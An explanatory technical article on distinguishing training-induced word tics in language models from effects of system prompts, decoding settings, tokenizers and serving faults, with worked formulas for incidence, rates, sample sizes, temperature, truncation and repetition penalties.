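# Telling training-induced word tics apart from decoding, prompting and tokenizer effects

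## How a model's words are produced, and where a tic can enter

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People who read a lot of one model's output tend to notice words that turn up too often. "Delve" in scientific abstracts is the best-known example, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models increasingly used goblins in their metaphors. A *word tic* is a word or phrase that recurs across a model's responses with little connection to what each response needs.

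A model may overuse a word because of its training or for other reasons, though readers usually blame training. Training can leave a model with a *learned preference*, a raised probability for a word that is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The word may also come from instructions the reader never sees, the settings that govern random choice, a server fault, or the way the system cuts text into pieces. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists six possible explanations for overused words and a seventh entry for everything else, including temperature settings. Telling these causes apart requires some understanding of how a model produces a response.

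### From prompt to text

*Chat templates*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models, gives a short example in which a developer instructs a chatbot always to respond in the style of a pirate. A user then asks it how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

The *system prompt* is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. The model continues a single sequence of text, so the software joins the system prompt and the user's message with a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where each message starts and whose it is. A last marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Templates differ even between models derived from the same Mistral model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and Hugging Face warns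 that using the wrong markers makes such models drastically worse.

The *tokenizer* then splits the joined text into *tokens*, units that are often a word or part of one. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare word may take several. For every token t in its vocabulary the model computes a score s(t), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(u))

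The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Because the probabilities add up to 1, raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others. A two-token word appears only if the model produces both tokens in order. If the first token has a probability of 10% and the second has a probability of 50% after the first, the word has a probability of 5%.

*Decoding* is the procedure that uses these probabilities to choose a token. The simplest version always takes the most probable token, but chat services commonly draw one at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the method used for the company's Claude models. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities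 from the longer text, so an unlikely early draw can affect everything after it. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends its turn or the text reaches a length limit. The tokenizer then joins the tokens into readable text.

The pirate chatbot opens its answer with "Matey" and later addresses "me hearties" because of one line in its system prompt. The weights also contribute, since the model learned how a pirate talks from its training text, but with a different system prompt "hearties" would almost certainly disappear. Someone who saw only the answers, day after day, could reasonably mistake the word for a tic of the model.

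The hardware and software that run these steps can also introduce unexpected tokens. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimizations. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on one of them occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, and some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. The fault was in the infrastructure, so retraining the model would have been the wrong fix.

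### The training stages

Before any of this, developers train the model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the stages, and the data used in each, for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, the other on long documents. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, training on pairs of answers makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring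 procedure rewards some of them (by checking a mathematical result, for instance), and training makes the rewarded kind more likely.

Other developers order the later stages differently. *Olmo 3* puts preference tuning before reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models before and after post-training, gives the opposite order for Apertus 1.5, followed by a final alignment stage.

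A word can gain probability at any stage of training, including pretraining. In post-training, it may be frequent in the example answers, more frequent in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, or happen to occur in answers that earned a high reward for other reasons. Some base models have also already been trained on chatbot prose. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into the middle stage of training, before post-training began.

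A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If the model uses a word often on Monday and rarely on Tuesday, and nobody has replaced the weights, the change must come from the prompts, the settings, the software or chance.

### What counts as a word tic

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". This includes structural habits, such as praising every question. A word tic is a verbal tic that consists of a repeated word or phrase. An article on heart surgery will repeat "valve" many times because it needs the word, so repetition alone doesn't show a tic. A word's count is suspicious only if it is high relative to a *baseline*, the text or model used for comparison. The baseline must have the same purpose and audience as the text being examined.

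The definition also requires recurrence across responses. *Antislop* (2025) illustrates this at scale by comparing the output of 67 models with human writing and listing the 120 most over-represented words for each model. "Flickered" is on the list for 66 of the 67 models (98.5%), and "muttered" and "leaned" are each on it for 82.1%. A broken server at one company could hardly explain a pattern that wide. But the words are plainly the vocabulary of fiction, so the kind of writing the models had to produce must matter too.

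A model can also repeat a word many times inside a single response, sometimes because it is stuck in a *repetition loop* and keeps producing the same text. Wu and colleagues rightly separate this local repetition from lexical preference, since a total count mixes the two. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses of 500 words each, and 40 of them contain "tapestry" once. The word's *rate* is 80 per million words, and its *incidence*, the share of responses that contain it, is 4%. If instead a single response gets stuck in a loop and prints the word 40 times, and no other response uses it, the rate is still 80 per million but the incidence is only 0.1%. In that case the model has no general habit of using the word.

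### Why a count alone identifies no cause

Incidence filters out the lone loop, but it cannot say where a widespread word comes from. What a reader counts is the joint product of the weights, the prompt, the tokenizer, the decoding settings and the serving software. Quite different combinations can give the same figure. Suppose again that "tapestry" appears in 4% of responses. Any of these invented situations would produce it:

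- The weights give the word a 4% chance of appearing in a response, whatever the system prompt.
- A tenth of the traffic comes through one operator's storytelling persona, where 40% of responses contain the word. Elsewhere it never appears.
- The word has a single opening in each response, where the model gives it a probability of 3%. Decoding discards rival tokens that hold 25% of the probability and rescales the rest, so the word's chance becomes 3/0.75, or 4%.
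- A serving fault inserts the word into one request in 25.

Only the first is a simple learned preference that shows up everywhere. In the third, the weights produce most of the effect and decoding adds the last percentage point, so the effect has no single cause.

These causes can also offset each other. Willison (2026) reproduces an instruction that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex, telling the model never to mention goblins, gremlins and several other creatures unless the user's query clearly called for them. Such an instruction can lower a word's count while the preference for it stays in the weights, so a low count does not prove that the preference is absent.

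Responses from a model with the same name may come from different weights. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating itself. Pooling responses from that whole week would have combined data from two models. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model identifier, the time of each response, the system instructions, the conversation history and the generation settings. For a model with downloadable weights, the record should also include the chat template and the inference software.

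With such a record, an investigator can change one element, hold the others fixed and count again. Which elements they can change depends on their access. Someone who downloads an open model controls every step. A customer of a hosted service can vary the prompt and perhaps the temperature, but cannot check what the server does. A person typing into a chat application may not even know which system prompt is in use.

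### Why these checks come before the search for a training cause

*Training-data attribution* means tracing a behaviour to the training examples or reward scores that produced it. Finding a word in the training data is weak evidence that the data caused the tic, because such a search nearly always succeeds.

An investigator who searches a model's training data for a suspected tic can find plenty of examples even if the model uses the word no more than people do. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for finding exact matches between a model's output and its training text, reports that the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.6 billion in post-training. Of the 21 words that Juzek and Ward identified as overused by ChatGPT in scientific writing, "underscoring" is the rarest on Wikipedia, at 0.20 occurrences per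 million words. At that rate, with a cautious estimate of two tokens per word, the full training set would contain about 460,000 instances of "underscoring", and the post-training data alone about 160. The second figure is rough because post-training data includes a good deal of mathematics and code.

Finding examples of a word in the training data is almost no evidence that training caused its excess, because the chance of finding them is close to 100% either way. Liu and colleagues themselves caution against reading the documents their tool retrieves as causes of the output. Comparing frequencies is more informative. If a word is fifty times as common in the fine-tuning answers as in ordinary prose, that is a real lead, but it doesn't show whether the excess that readers noticed came from the weights or from something else, such as a persona prompt.

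Even when training is certainly responsible for an output, the passages that best match it may not be the ones that influenced it most. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the 365 million training passages of an 8-billion-parameter model for those behind its answers to factual prompts. One search ranked passages by the words they shared with the prompt and answer. Another used gradients, which estimate how training on a passage would change the model's predictions. The researchers then gave the model one extra training step on each top-ranked passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages from the word search raised it by 0.83% on average and those from the gradient search by 2.11%, although the word search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact.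 These results concern facts and may not carry over to habits of style. But no passage "states" a style word as it would a fact, so word matching seems unlikely to do better there.

Proving that training caused a tic takes more work than testing the prompt or the sampling settings. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B to its preference data, 378,341 pairs of answers. Ranking the pairs by how likely they were to have caused the behaviour cost between $30 and $500, depending on the method. To test whether the top-ranked pairs were responsible, the researchers had to alter the data and retrain the model from its supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, which was possible only because the developer had released the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. Removing a system prompt or changing a sampling setting takes an afternoon and a few hundred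 responses, and if the word disappears, there may be no training cause to look for.

| Possible cause | Where it enters | In the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable baseline | In the comparison, after the model has written | No |
| System prompt, persona or conversation history | In the text that precedes the response | No |
| Wrong or altered chat template | When software joins the messages into one text | No |
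| Tokenizer effect or under-trained token (one the model rarely or never saw in training) | When text becomes tokens, or when the model scores a token it barely learned | Partly |
| Learned preference | In the next-token probabilities, as a result of training | Yes |
| Sampling settings | When decoding chooses a token | No |
| Serving fault | While servers compute the probabilities or select from them | No |
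| Repetition loop | When earlier output becomes input for the next token | Partly |

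## Showing that a word is overused

Readers can wrongly conclude that a model overuses a word, because people tend to remember the responses that contained it and forget the rest. Before looking for a cause, an investigator needs to count the word in the model's output and in a suitable baseline, then check that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Incidence and rate

Take N responses of the same general kind from one model. If H of them contain the word at least once, and the word occurs K times in a total of W words, then

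incidence = H / N

rate = 1,000,000 × K / W

Wu and colleagues include the same incidence formula in a proposed measurement protocol, which they have not yet tested on data. They propose calculating it separately for each model, language and subject area, and counting final answers separately from any visible reasoning. The investigator should also decide on the matching rule beforehand, including whether "delving" counts as "delve" and whether a search for "baker" should skip people named Baker.

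Incidence and rate can rank two words in opposite orders. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, using five variations on the prompt "Write a story." The name Elias has the higher incidence, appearing in 26.5% of the stories against 16.7% for Mara. But Mara has the higher rate, at 5,200 per million words against 2,428 for Elias. The stories average 640 words, so these figures imply that Elias appears about six times, on average, in the stories that include the name, and Mara about twenty times.

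A model picks a character's name once and then has to repeat it throughout the story. Incidence counts that choice only once, so it measures a preference for a name better than the rate does. The rate is more informative for a word like "flickered", where each use is a new choice, though a single repetition loop can inflate it.

A phrase's rate can be calculated by pooling all the text or by averaging the rates of individual responses, and two rates are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. If a 50-word response contains a phrase once and a 950-word response doesn't contain it, the pooled rate is 1 per 1,000 words, but the average of the two responses' rates (20 and 0) is 10 per 1,000. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing habits, compares an average of response rates with a pooled rate for human text, and lists this mismatch among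 its weaknesses.

### What to compare the model with

Each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human text of the same genre | Does the model use the word more than people do? | The human texts may differ in age, purpose or length |
| An earlier version of the model | Did an update change the word's frequency? | Both versions may overuse the word |
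| Another model | Is the habit peculiar to this model? | Both models may overuse the word |
| The base model | Did post-training raise the word's probability? | A base model doesn't answer requests, so the two may need different prompts |

Most complaints about a word implicitly compare the model with people. For the name "Elias", it hardly matters which human fiction is used for the comparison. Hamilton and Mimno found the name 2.7 times per million words in 2,700 contemporary novels and 1.25 times per million in 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit. Both rates are far below the models' rate, which is about 900 times the rate in the novels.

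Overuse of the em dash is harder to show. The 18 models in *SlopBench* averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while none of its four human collections exceeded 0.041. But those collections consist of emails by Enron employees, old blog posts, tweets and Discord messages. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that typography and the age of the texts may explain part of the gap. Edited magazine essays would probably contain far more em dashes, so the models would look less unusual beside them.

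A better baseline has people and models respond to the same prompts. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) takes prompts and human stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum and gives the prompts to models. It finds that the human narratives are consistently less similar to each other. It doesn't count words, but the same design would suit a word count. The design is imperfect because people on Reddit choose which prompts to answer and the models don't.

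Comparing models with each other can hide a habit they share. GPT-5.4 Mini uses "lighthouse" 1,328 times per million words in Hamilton and Mimno's stories, which is about 240 times the rate in the novels but looks low next to 9,012 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparing models is much more revealing for the name "Elias", which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite uses 10,752 times per million words and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.3 times. The pooled figure of 2,428 is far from both rates.

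### Turning two frequencies into a measure of overuse

The simplest measure is a ratio. *Antislop* generates 2,000 responses per model to creative writing prompts from Reddit and divides each word's frequency by its frequency in human text:

ratio = frequency in model output / frequency in human text

For Google's gemma-3-12b, the ratio is 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 2,882 for the word "shimmered". It is 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", which is "heart hammered against ribs" with minor words removed.

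These ratios depend heavily on the human frequency used as the denominator. For single words, that frequency comes from wordfreq, a general word list, although the models were writing fiction. "Shimmered" would be more common in novels than in general text, whoever wrote them. For phrases, *Antislop* uses Reddit stories and old books, which are a fairer match. The ratio is also unstable when a word is very rare. In Hamilton and Mimno's Reddit collection, "Elara" occurs six times in roughly 184 million words, all in three stories. One more author with a heroine called Elara could easily halve the ratio. In the novels the rate rounds to zero, so no sensible ratio can be calculated.

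A difference between frequencies avoids this problem. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used both measures on more than 14 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's 2021–22 trend to get an expected share q of abstracts containing the word in 2024, and compared it with the observed share p:

excess ratio = p / q

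excess gap = p − q

Kobak and colleagues found a ratio of 28.0 for "delves" and a gap of 4.5 percentage points, one of the largest, for "potential". The ratio picks out rare words and the gap common ones, so it makes sense to report both. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts is tenfold but adds 0.9 points, whereas a rise from 50% to 60% adds ten points with a ratio of 1.2. Kobak and colleagues left out words that appeared in fewer than one abstract in 10,000, which removes the least stable ratios. Their corpus mixes human and machine writing, so the figures measure a change in published abstracts and only indirectly a model's own word use.

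*SlopBench* covers 112 tasks in email, essays, social posts and workplace chat, with up to ten responses from each model to each task, 19,928 in all. One part of the benchmark scores how often models use seventeen fixed constructions compared with human texts. A construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more than the human texts do, rises to 100 at three times the human rate, and gets a flat 50 if the human texts never contain it. Apart from the flat 50s, only one of 64 combinations of construction and type of writing scored strictly between 0 and 100, so the scale is close to a yes-or-no measure and the raw rates are more useful here. For "delve" and "tapestry", the median model was at or below the human rate in all four types of writing. A word's reputation as a tic may come from older models or other genres, so the investigator has to measure it again for the model and task in question.

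It is also possible to measure repetition without human text. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N characters, then

Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names. The ratio is 20 × 19 / (100 × 99), or 3.8%. Under ordinary prompting, the models in the study averaged 7.3%.

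This measure needs no list of suspicious names, so it catches favourites that nobody has thought to look for. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, new ones took their place, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories, which a count of the old names would have missed. But the measure has no baseline for overuse, because human authors reuse names too, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open what level of repetition would be normal. They do compare the names with birth registers, and Leo accounts for 16.6% of characters in the French stories but 0.7% of French births. The result also depends on what counts as the same name. Their most effective method for reducing repetition gave a ratio of 0.4% with full names, but 1.0% when Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne counted as one name. Each combination of model and method had a single run of about 200 stories, so the study can't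 show how much the figures would vary between runs.

The approach works well for names because every character needs one and the alternatives are easy to list. "Tapestry" has no obvious set of alternatives, so most word tics still need to be compared with a baseline.

### Uses that the request calls for

Some occurrences of a suspected tic are perfectly appropriate. Wu and colleagues propose a second measure for this, the contextually unwarranted incidence. Annotators read each response that contains the word and judge whether at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate:

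unwarranted incidence = responses with an unwarranted use / N

If 40 of 1,000 responses contain "tapestry" and 12 of those use it only to answer questions about textiles, the incidence is 4% but the unwarranted incidence is 2.8%. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how often annotators agree and, where possible, hiding from them which model wrote each text. The baseline texts need to be annotated the same way, or the comparison will understate the model's overuse.

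Prompts can influence a model's word choice in less obvious ways. *SlopBench* measures how often a model starts its responses to the same task with the same five words. In 474 of 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening greeted the recipient named in the prompt, as in "hi carol thanks for reaching", which is a normal way to start an email. Removing greetings and headings lowered every model's score by 1.2 to 8.7 points but hardly changed the order of the models.

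*Antislop*'s list of words that many models overuse includes "containment" (on 77.6% of the individual models' lists) and "addendum" (74.6%). These words seem to reflect particular prompts more than habits of style. The prompts were perhaps inspired by the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project written as the files of an agency that locks up monsters. *Antislop* warns that its method is specific to a domain. If the words do reflect particular prompts, the choice of prompts within a domain also matters.

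Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, shows how much separating style from subject matter can change a result. The share of 2026 abstracts containing at least one word from a set of markers was 33.0 percentage points higher than expected. The excess fell to 14.7 points when the set was limited to words that three language models had all independently classified as style.

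### Length, prompts and conversations

A longer response has more chances to contain any given word. If each word of output has the same small chance r of being the suspected tic, a response of L words contains it with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᴸ

A word used at a rate of 80 per million words has an incidence of 1.6% in 200-word responses and 7.7% in 1,000-word responses. An update that only made responses longer could therefore look like the start of a tic. Comparing rates removes this effect for words that can occur anywhere in a response. But rates can mislead in the other direction for a phrase used only in openings or closings. If every response has one "I hope this helps", the phrase's rate falls as responses get longer. Reporting incidence, rate and average length together makes both problems visible, though a few very long responses can distort the average length. In *SlopBench*, three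 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1,120 responses ran to more than 2,000 words when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70, which was enough to give the model the worst length score of all.

Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than single responses to ten prompts. In one *SlopBench* email task, 78% of responses began with the same five words, against a median of 20% across tasks. Of the variation in repeated openings that the researchers could explain, 39% came from the task and 61% from the model. Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

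design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 1,000 responses give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Answers in the same conversation are also correlated, because a word in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

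To handle clustering, *Antislop* lets a word or phrase enter a model's list only if it occurs in responses to at least three prompts. This keeps out a hero's name from one long story. Roongta and colleagues use a more thorough method, a cluster bootstrap. They draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the responses to each drawn task, recalculate the scores, and repeat this 500 times. Only one of the 18 models had the same rank across its entire 95% interval. For word counts in chat transcripts, Wu and colleagues recommend treating the whole conversation as the unit.

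When estimating how often a word appears across a model's ordinary work, it is nearly always better to add prompts than to collect more responses to the same ones. Hamilton and Mimno's sample of 20,000 stories gives a precise estimate for one kind of request. They also report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but this sample doesn't itself establish that.

### How many responses are enough

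People often check a complaint about a word by asking the model a handful of questions. Suppose none of ten independent responses contains the word. If its true incidence, meaning the share of responses that contain it, is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.259, so the ten responses rule out only an incidence above about 26%, with 95% confidence. A test of this size would miss a word with an incidence of 4% two times out of three. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 responses, none containing the word.

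A few hits are just as hard to interpret. Two in ten responses are compatible with a true incidence anywhere from 2.5% to 56%.

Comparing two conditions, such as an old and a new version of a model, takes many more responses when the word is rare. Assume that the old version uses a word in 1 of every 1,000 responses and the new one in 2.75. The usual approximation for the number of responses needed from each version is

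n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₂ is 0.84. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.00275, n comes to about 9,600 responses per version. The number is this large because hits are so rare. Even 9,600 responses would contain only about 10 hits from the old version and 26 from the new.

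Detecting a rise by the same factor from 4% to 11% would require only about 220 responses per version. More responses are needed when they are clustered by prompt. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.05 between responses to the same prompt, the requirement rises from 9,600 to about 13,900.

### Screening thousands of words

These calculations assume that the investigator chose the word in advance. Investigators often count every word instead and look for the largest excesses, which guarantees some false alarms. Kobak and colleagues screened 26,600 words. If none had changed and each were tested separately at the 5% level, about 1,330 would still appear to have changed.

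One remedy is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. For 26,600 words the threshold is about 0.000002, and detecting the rise from 1 to 2.75 in 1,000 would take about 38,000 responses per version instead of 9,600. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use Holm's variant when comparing methods for reducing repetition. Holm's variant applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and a slightly milder one to each p-value after that, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. This gains some power, but very little when the list has thousands of words and few real effects.

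It is usually better to discover candidates in one sample and test them in another, as Wu and colleagues recommend. Testing ten candidates in the second sample requires correcting for only ten tests, which lowers the required sample size there to about 16,000 responses per version. The fresh sample also corrects exaggerated estimates. Suppose 1,000 words each have a true incidence of 1%. In a sample of 100 responses, about three of those words will appear in five or more responses by chance, and they will top the list of candidates. In a second sample, their incidence will most likely fall back to about 1%.

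The two samples should contain different prompts. If both contain responses to the same prompts, a word that belongs to the subject of one popular prompt will pass the second test as easily as the first. Lee splits journals in the same way, choosing marker words on one half and measuring their excess on the other.

Lee also runs the whole analysis on years before ChatGPT, when no real effect was possible. Single words in these placebo years still showed an excess of up to 2.2 percentage points. By comparison, the Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3%. Through the placebo years, Lee also found that changes in the mix of journals and in the headings of structured abstracts had produced a spurious thirtyfold excess.

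The equivalent placebo test for a model runs the full procedure on two samples drawn from the same version, with the same settings but different prompts. Any words it flags are false alarms, and their number and the size of their excesses show how large an excess has to be before it needs an explanation.

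## Sampling settings

Decoding may cause part of a word's confirmed excess. This is easy to check, because anyone who controls the sampling settings can change them and count the word again. The settings also follow short formulas, which show how large an excess each one could produce.

### Temperature

*Temperature*, written T, divides every token's score before the software converts scores into probabilities. If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the probability after the adjustment is

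q(t) = exp(s(t)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T) = p(t)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called *greedy decoding*, which is what software normally does when the temperature is set to 0.

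Suppose a model is describing a lamp and has three possible next words, each a single token: "gleamed" (0.40), "glowed" (0.35) and "shone" (0.25). At temperature T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of "gleamed" rises from 0.40 to 0.16/0.345, or about 0.46. The table also includes truncation and penalties, explained below.

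| Setting | "gleamed" | "glowed" | "shone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, nothing else | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2, top-p with P = 0.7, or min-p with m = 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Presence penalty of 1, after one earlier "gleamed" | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only greedy output would find "gleamed" every time and might infer an overwhelming preference, although the weights barely favour the word.

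The effect is simplest in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For any two tokens a and b,

ln(q(a)/q(b)) = (1/T) × ln(p(a)/p(b))

Temperature therefore multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. "Gleamed" is 1.14 times as likely as "glowed" at T = 1, and the ratio grows to 1.31 at T = 0.5 and 1.95 at T = 0.2. Since 1/T is always positive, the log-odds never change sign, so temperature can strengthen or weaken a preference at a given position but cannot make "glowed" more likely than "gleamed" here.

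Lowering the temperature can almost eliminate a tic that is never the model's leading choice, even though the weights are unchanged. Suppose that at T = 1 a word has a probability of 4%, the leading token has 60%, and nine others have 4% each. At T = 0.5 the word's probability falls to 0.4%, and at T = 1.5 it rises to 6.2%.

### From one choice to a whole response

The log-odds rule holds only while the preceding text stays the same. In a whole response, temperature also affects earlier choices, which change the context for later ones.

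Lowering the temperature can change which of two words is more common across whole stories, even if it doesn't change which is more likely at any single position. For example, a story might open with "She" (probability 0.55) or "He" (0.45) and later use either "whispered" or "murmured". After "She", the model gives "whispered" 0.6 and "murmured" 0.4. After "He", it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At T = 1, "whispered" appears in 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 of the stories, or 38%, so "murmured" is more common. The share of "whispered" rises to 42% at T = 0.5 and 65% at T = 0.2. Under greedy decoding, every story opens with "She" and uses "whispered".

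Greedy decoding can choose the less probable of two words if the tokenizer splits that word. Suppose one word is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and another has a first token with a probability of 0.40 and a second with a probability of 0.6 given the first. Greedy decoding always produces the two-token word, because 0.40 is higher than 0.30, even though that word's overall probability is only 0.24.

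### Truncation

*Truncation* discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Three versions are common:

- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Top-p* goes down the list from the most probable token and stops once the tokens it has kept hold a total probability of at least P.
- *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least m times that of the most probable one.

All three then rescale what remains. If the kept tokens have a total probability of K, each of them gets

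q(t) = p(t) / K

and every other token gets zero. In the lamp example all three rules drop "shone", so "gleamed" rises to 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. The ratio between "gleamed" and "glowed" stays the same.

Under top-p, K is at least P, so truncation can multiply a surviving token's probability by at most 1/P at any one position. That limit is about 1.11 for a threshold of 0.9 and 1.01 for 0.99, the lower of the two typical values that Anthropic gives for Claude. Raising "tapestry" from 3% to 4%, as in the invented case earlier, would require discarding a quarter of the probability, but top-p with a threshold of 0.99 discards at most 1%. Top-p at the usual settings is therefore a poor explanation for a large excess at a single position.

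Top-k has no such limit. If a story needs a character's name and the 50 most probable names together have only 30% of the probability, top-k with k = 50 more than triples the chance of each. Min-p can have a similar effect when the most probable token has only a modest probability and the rest is spread thinly across many others.

Temperature and truncation also interact. Many programs apply temperature before truncation, so lowering the temperature can change which tokens are kept. With P = 0.8 and T = 1, truncation keeps all three words because the first two have a combined probability of only 0.75. At T = 0.5, their combined probability rises to 0.82, so truncation removes "shone". Other programs truncate first, so two systems with identical settings can produce different word frequencies.

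### Penalties and odd substitutes

Penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, mainly to prevent repetition loops. Let c(t) be the number of times token t has appeared so far. A *frequency penalty* of α grows with every use:

s′(t) = s(t) − α × c(t)

A *presence penalty* of β subtracts the same amount however often the token has appeared:

s′(t) = s(t) − β, if c(t) ≥ 1

A *repetition penalty* of θ, a number above 1, rescales the score of any token that has appeared:

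s′(t) = s(t)/θ if the score is positive, or s(t) × θ if it is negative

Subtracting x from a token's score multiplies its odds against any unpenalized token by exp(−x), so a presence penalty of 1 multiplies them by 0.37. If "gleamed" has already appeared, this penalty lowers its probability from 0.40 to 0.20, below those of "glowed" and "shone". Penalties can therefore reverse a preference at a single position, which temperature and truncation cannot do.

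The effect of a repetition penalty is harder to predict, because it depends on the size of the raw scores. Suppose a repeated token scores 2 and its rival scores 1, which makes the repeated token 2.7 times as likely. A repetition penalty of 1.1 reduces that ratio to 2.3. Adding 18 to every score leaves the original probabilities the same, but with scores of 20 and 19 the same penalty reduces the ratio to 0.44, making the rival more likely. A value that works well for one model may therefore distort another's word choice.

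The displaced probability has to go somewhere, and it can end up on a strange word. Suppose that at each line of dialogue a model gives "said" 0.90, "replied" 0.05, "added" 0.03 and "intoned" 0.02. The software applies a frequency penalty of 0.5. By the middle of a long scene the model has used "said" ten times, "replied" four times, "added" three times and "intoned" never. Multiplying each probability by exp(−0.5 × c) and rescaling gives

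| Word | Earlier uses | Original probability | Probability after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | 10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| replied | 4 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| added | 3 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| intoned | 0 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

"Intoned" is now the most probable word. If this happens in most long scenes, the word will appear in a large share of responses and look just like a tic. The weights alone would hardly ever produce it, but readers might reasonably blame the fiction in the training data.

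If a penalty causes this kind of substitution, the odd word should be rare near the start of a response, more common later as penalties build up, and rare throughout once the penalty is off. If a word is overused in opening sentences, a penalty on earlier output is an unlikely cause. However, some implementations also penalize tokens that appear in the prompt, which can steer the model away from the user's own words from the first line. Most programs also penalize tokens such as "the" and commas, so a strong frequency penalty can distort the grammar of a long text as well as its vocabulary.

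### Changing the settings and counting again

In a temperature sweep, the investigator generates responses to the same prompts at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and counts how often the word appears at each. The investigator should turn off truncation and penalties, or at least hold them fixed, and keep the length limit the same. Greedy decoding on a deterministic system gives only one distinct response per prompt, so it needs more prompts.

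If the word's incidence barely changes with temperature, the temperature setting is not causing the excess. If the incidence climbs steeply as the temperature falls, the word is probably the most likely choice in its usual contexts, or in the contexts that follow the model's most common openings. In that case, the preference comes from the weights and decoding amplifies it. If the incidence falls with the temperature, the word is probably one of the less likely choices. A word that appears only at high temperatures is more likely to come from the long tail of the token distribution.

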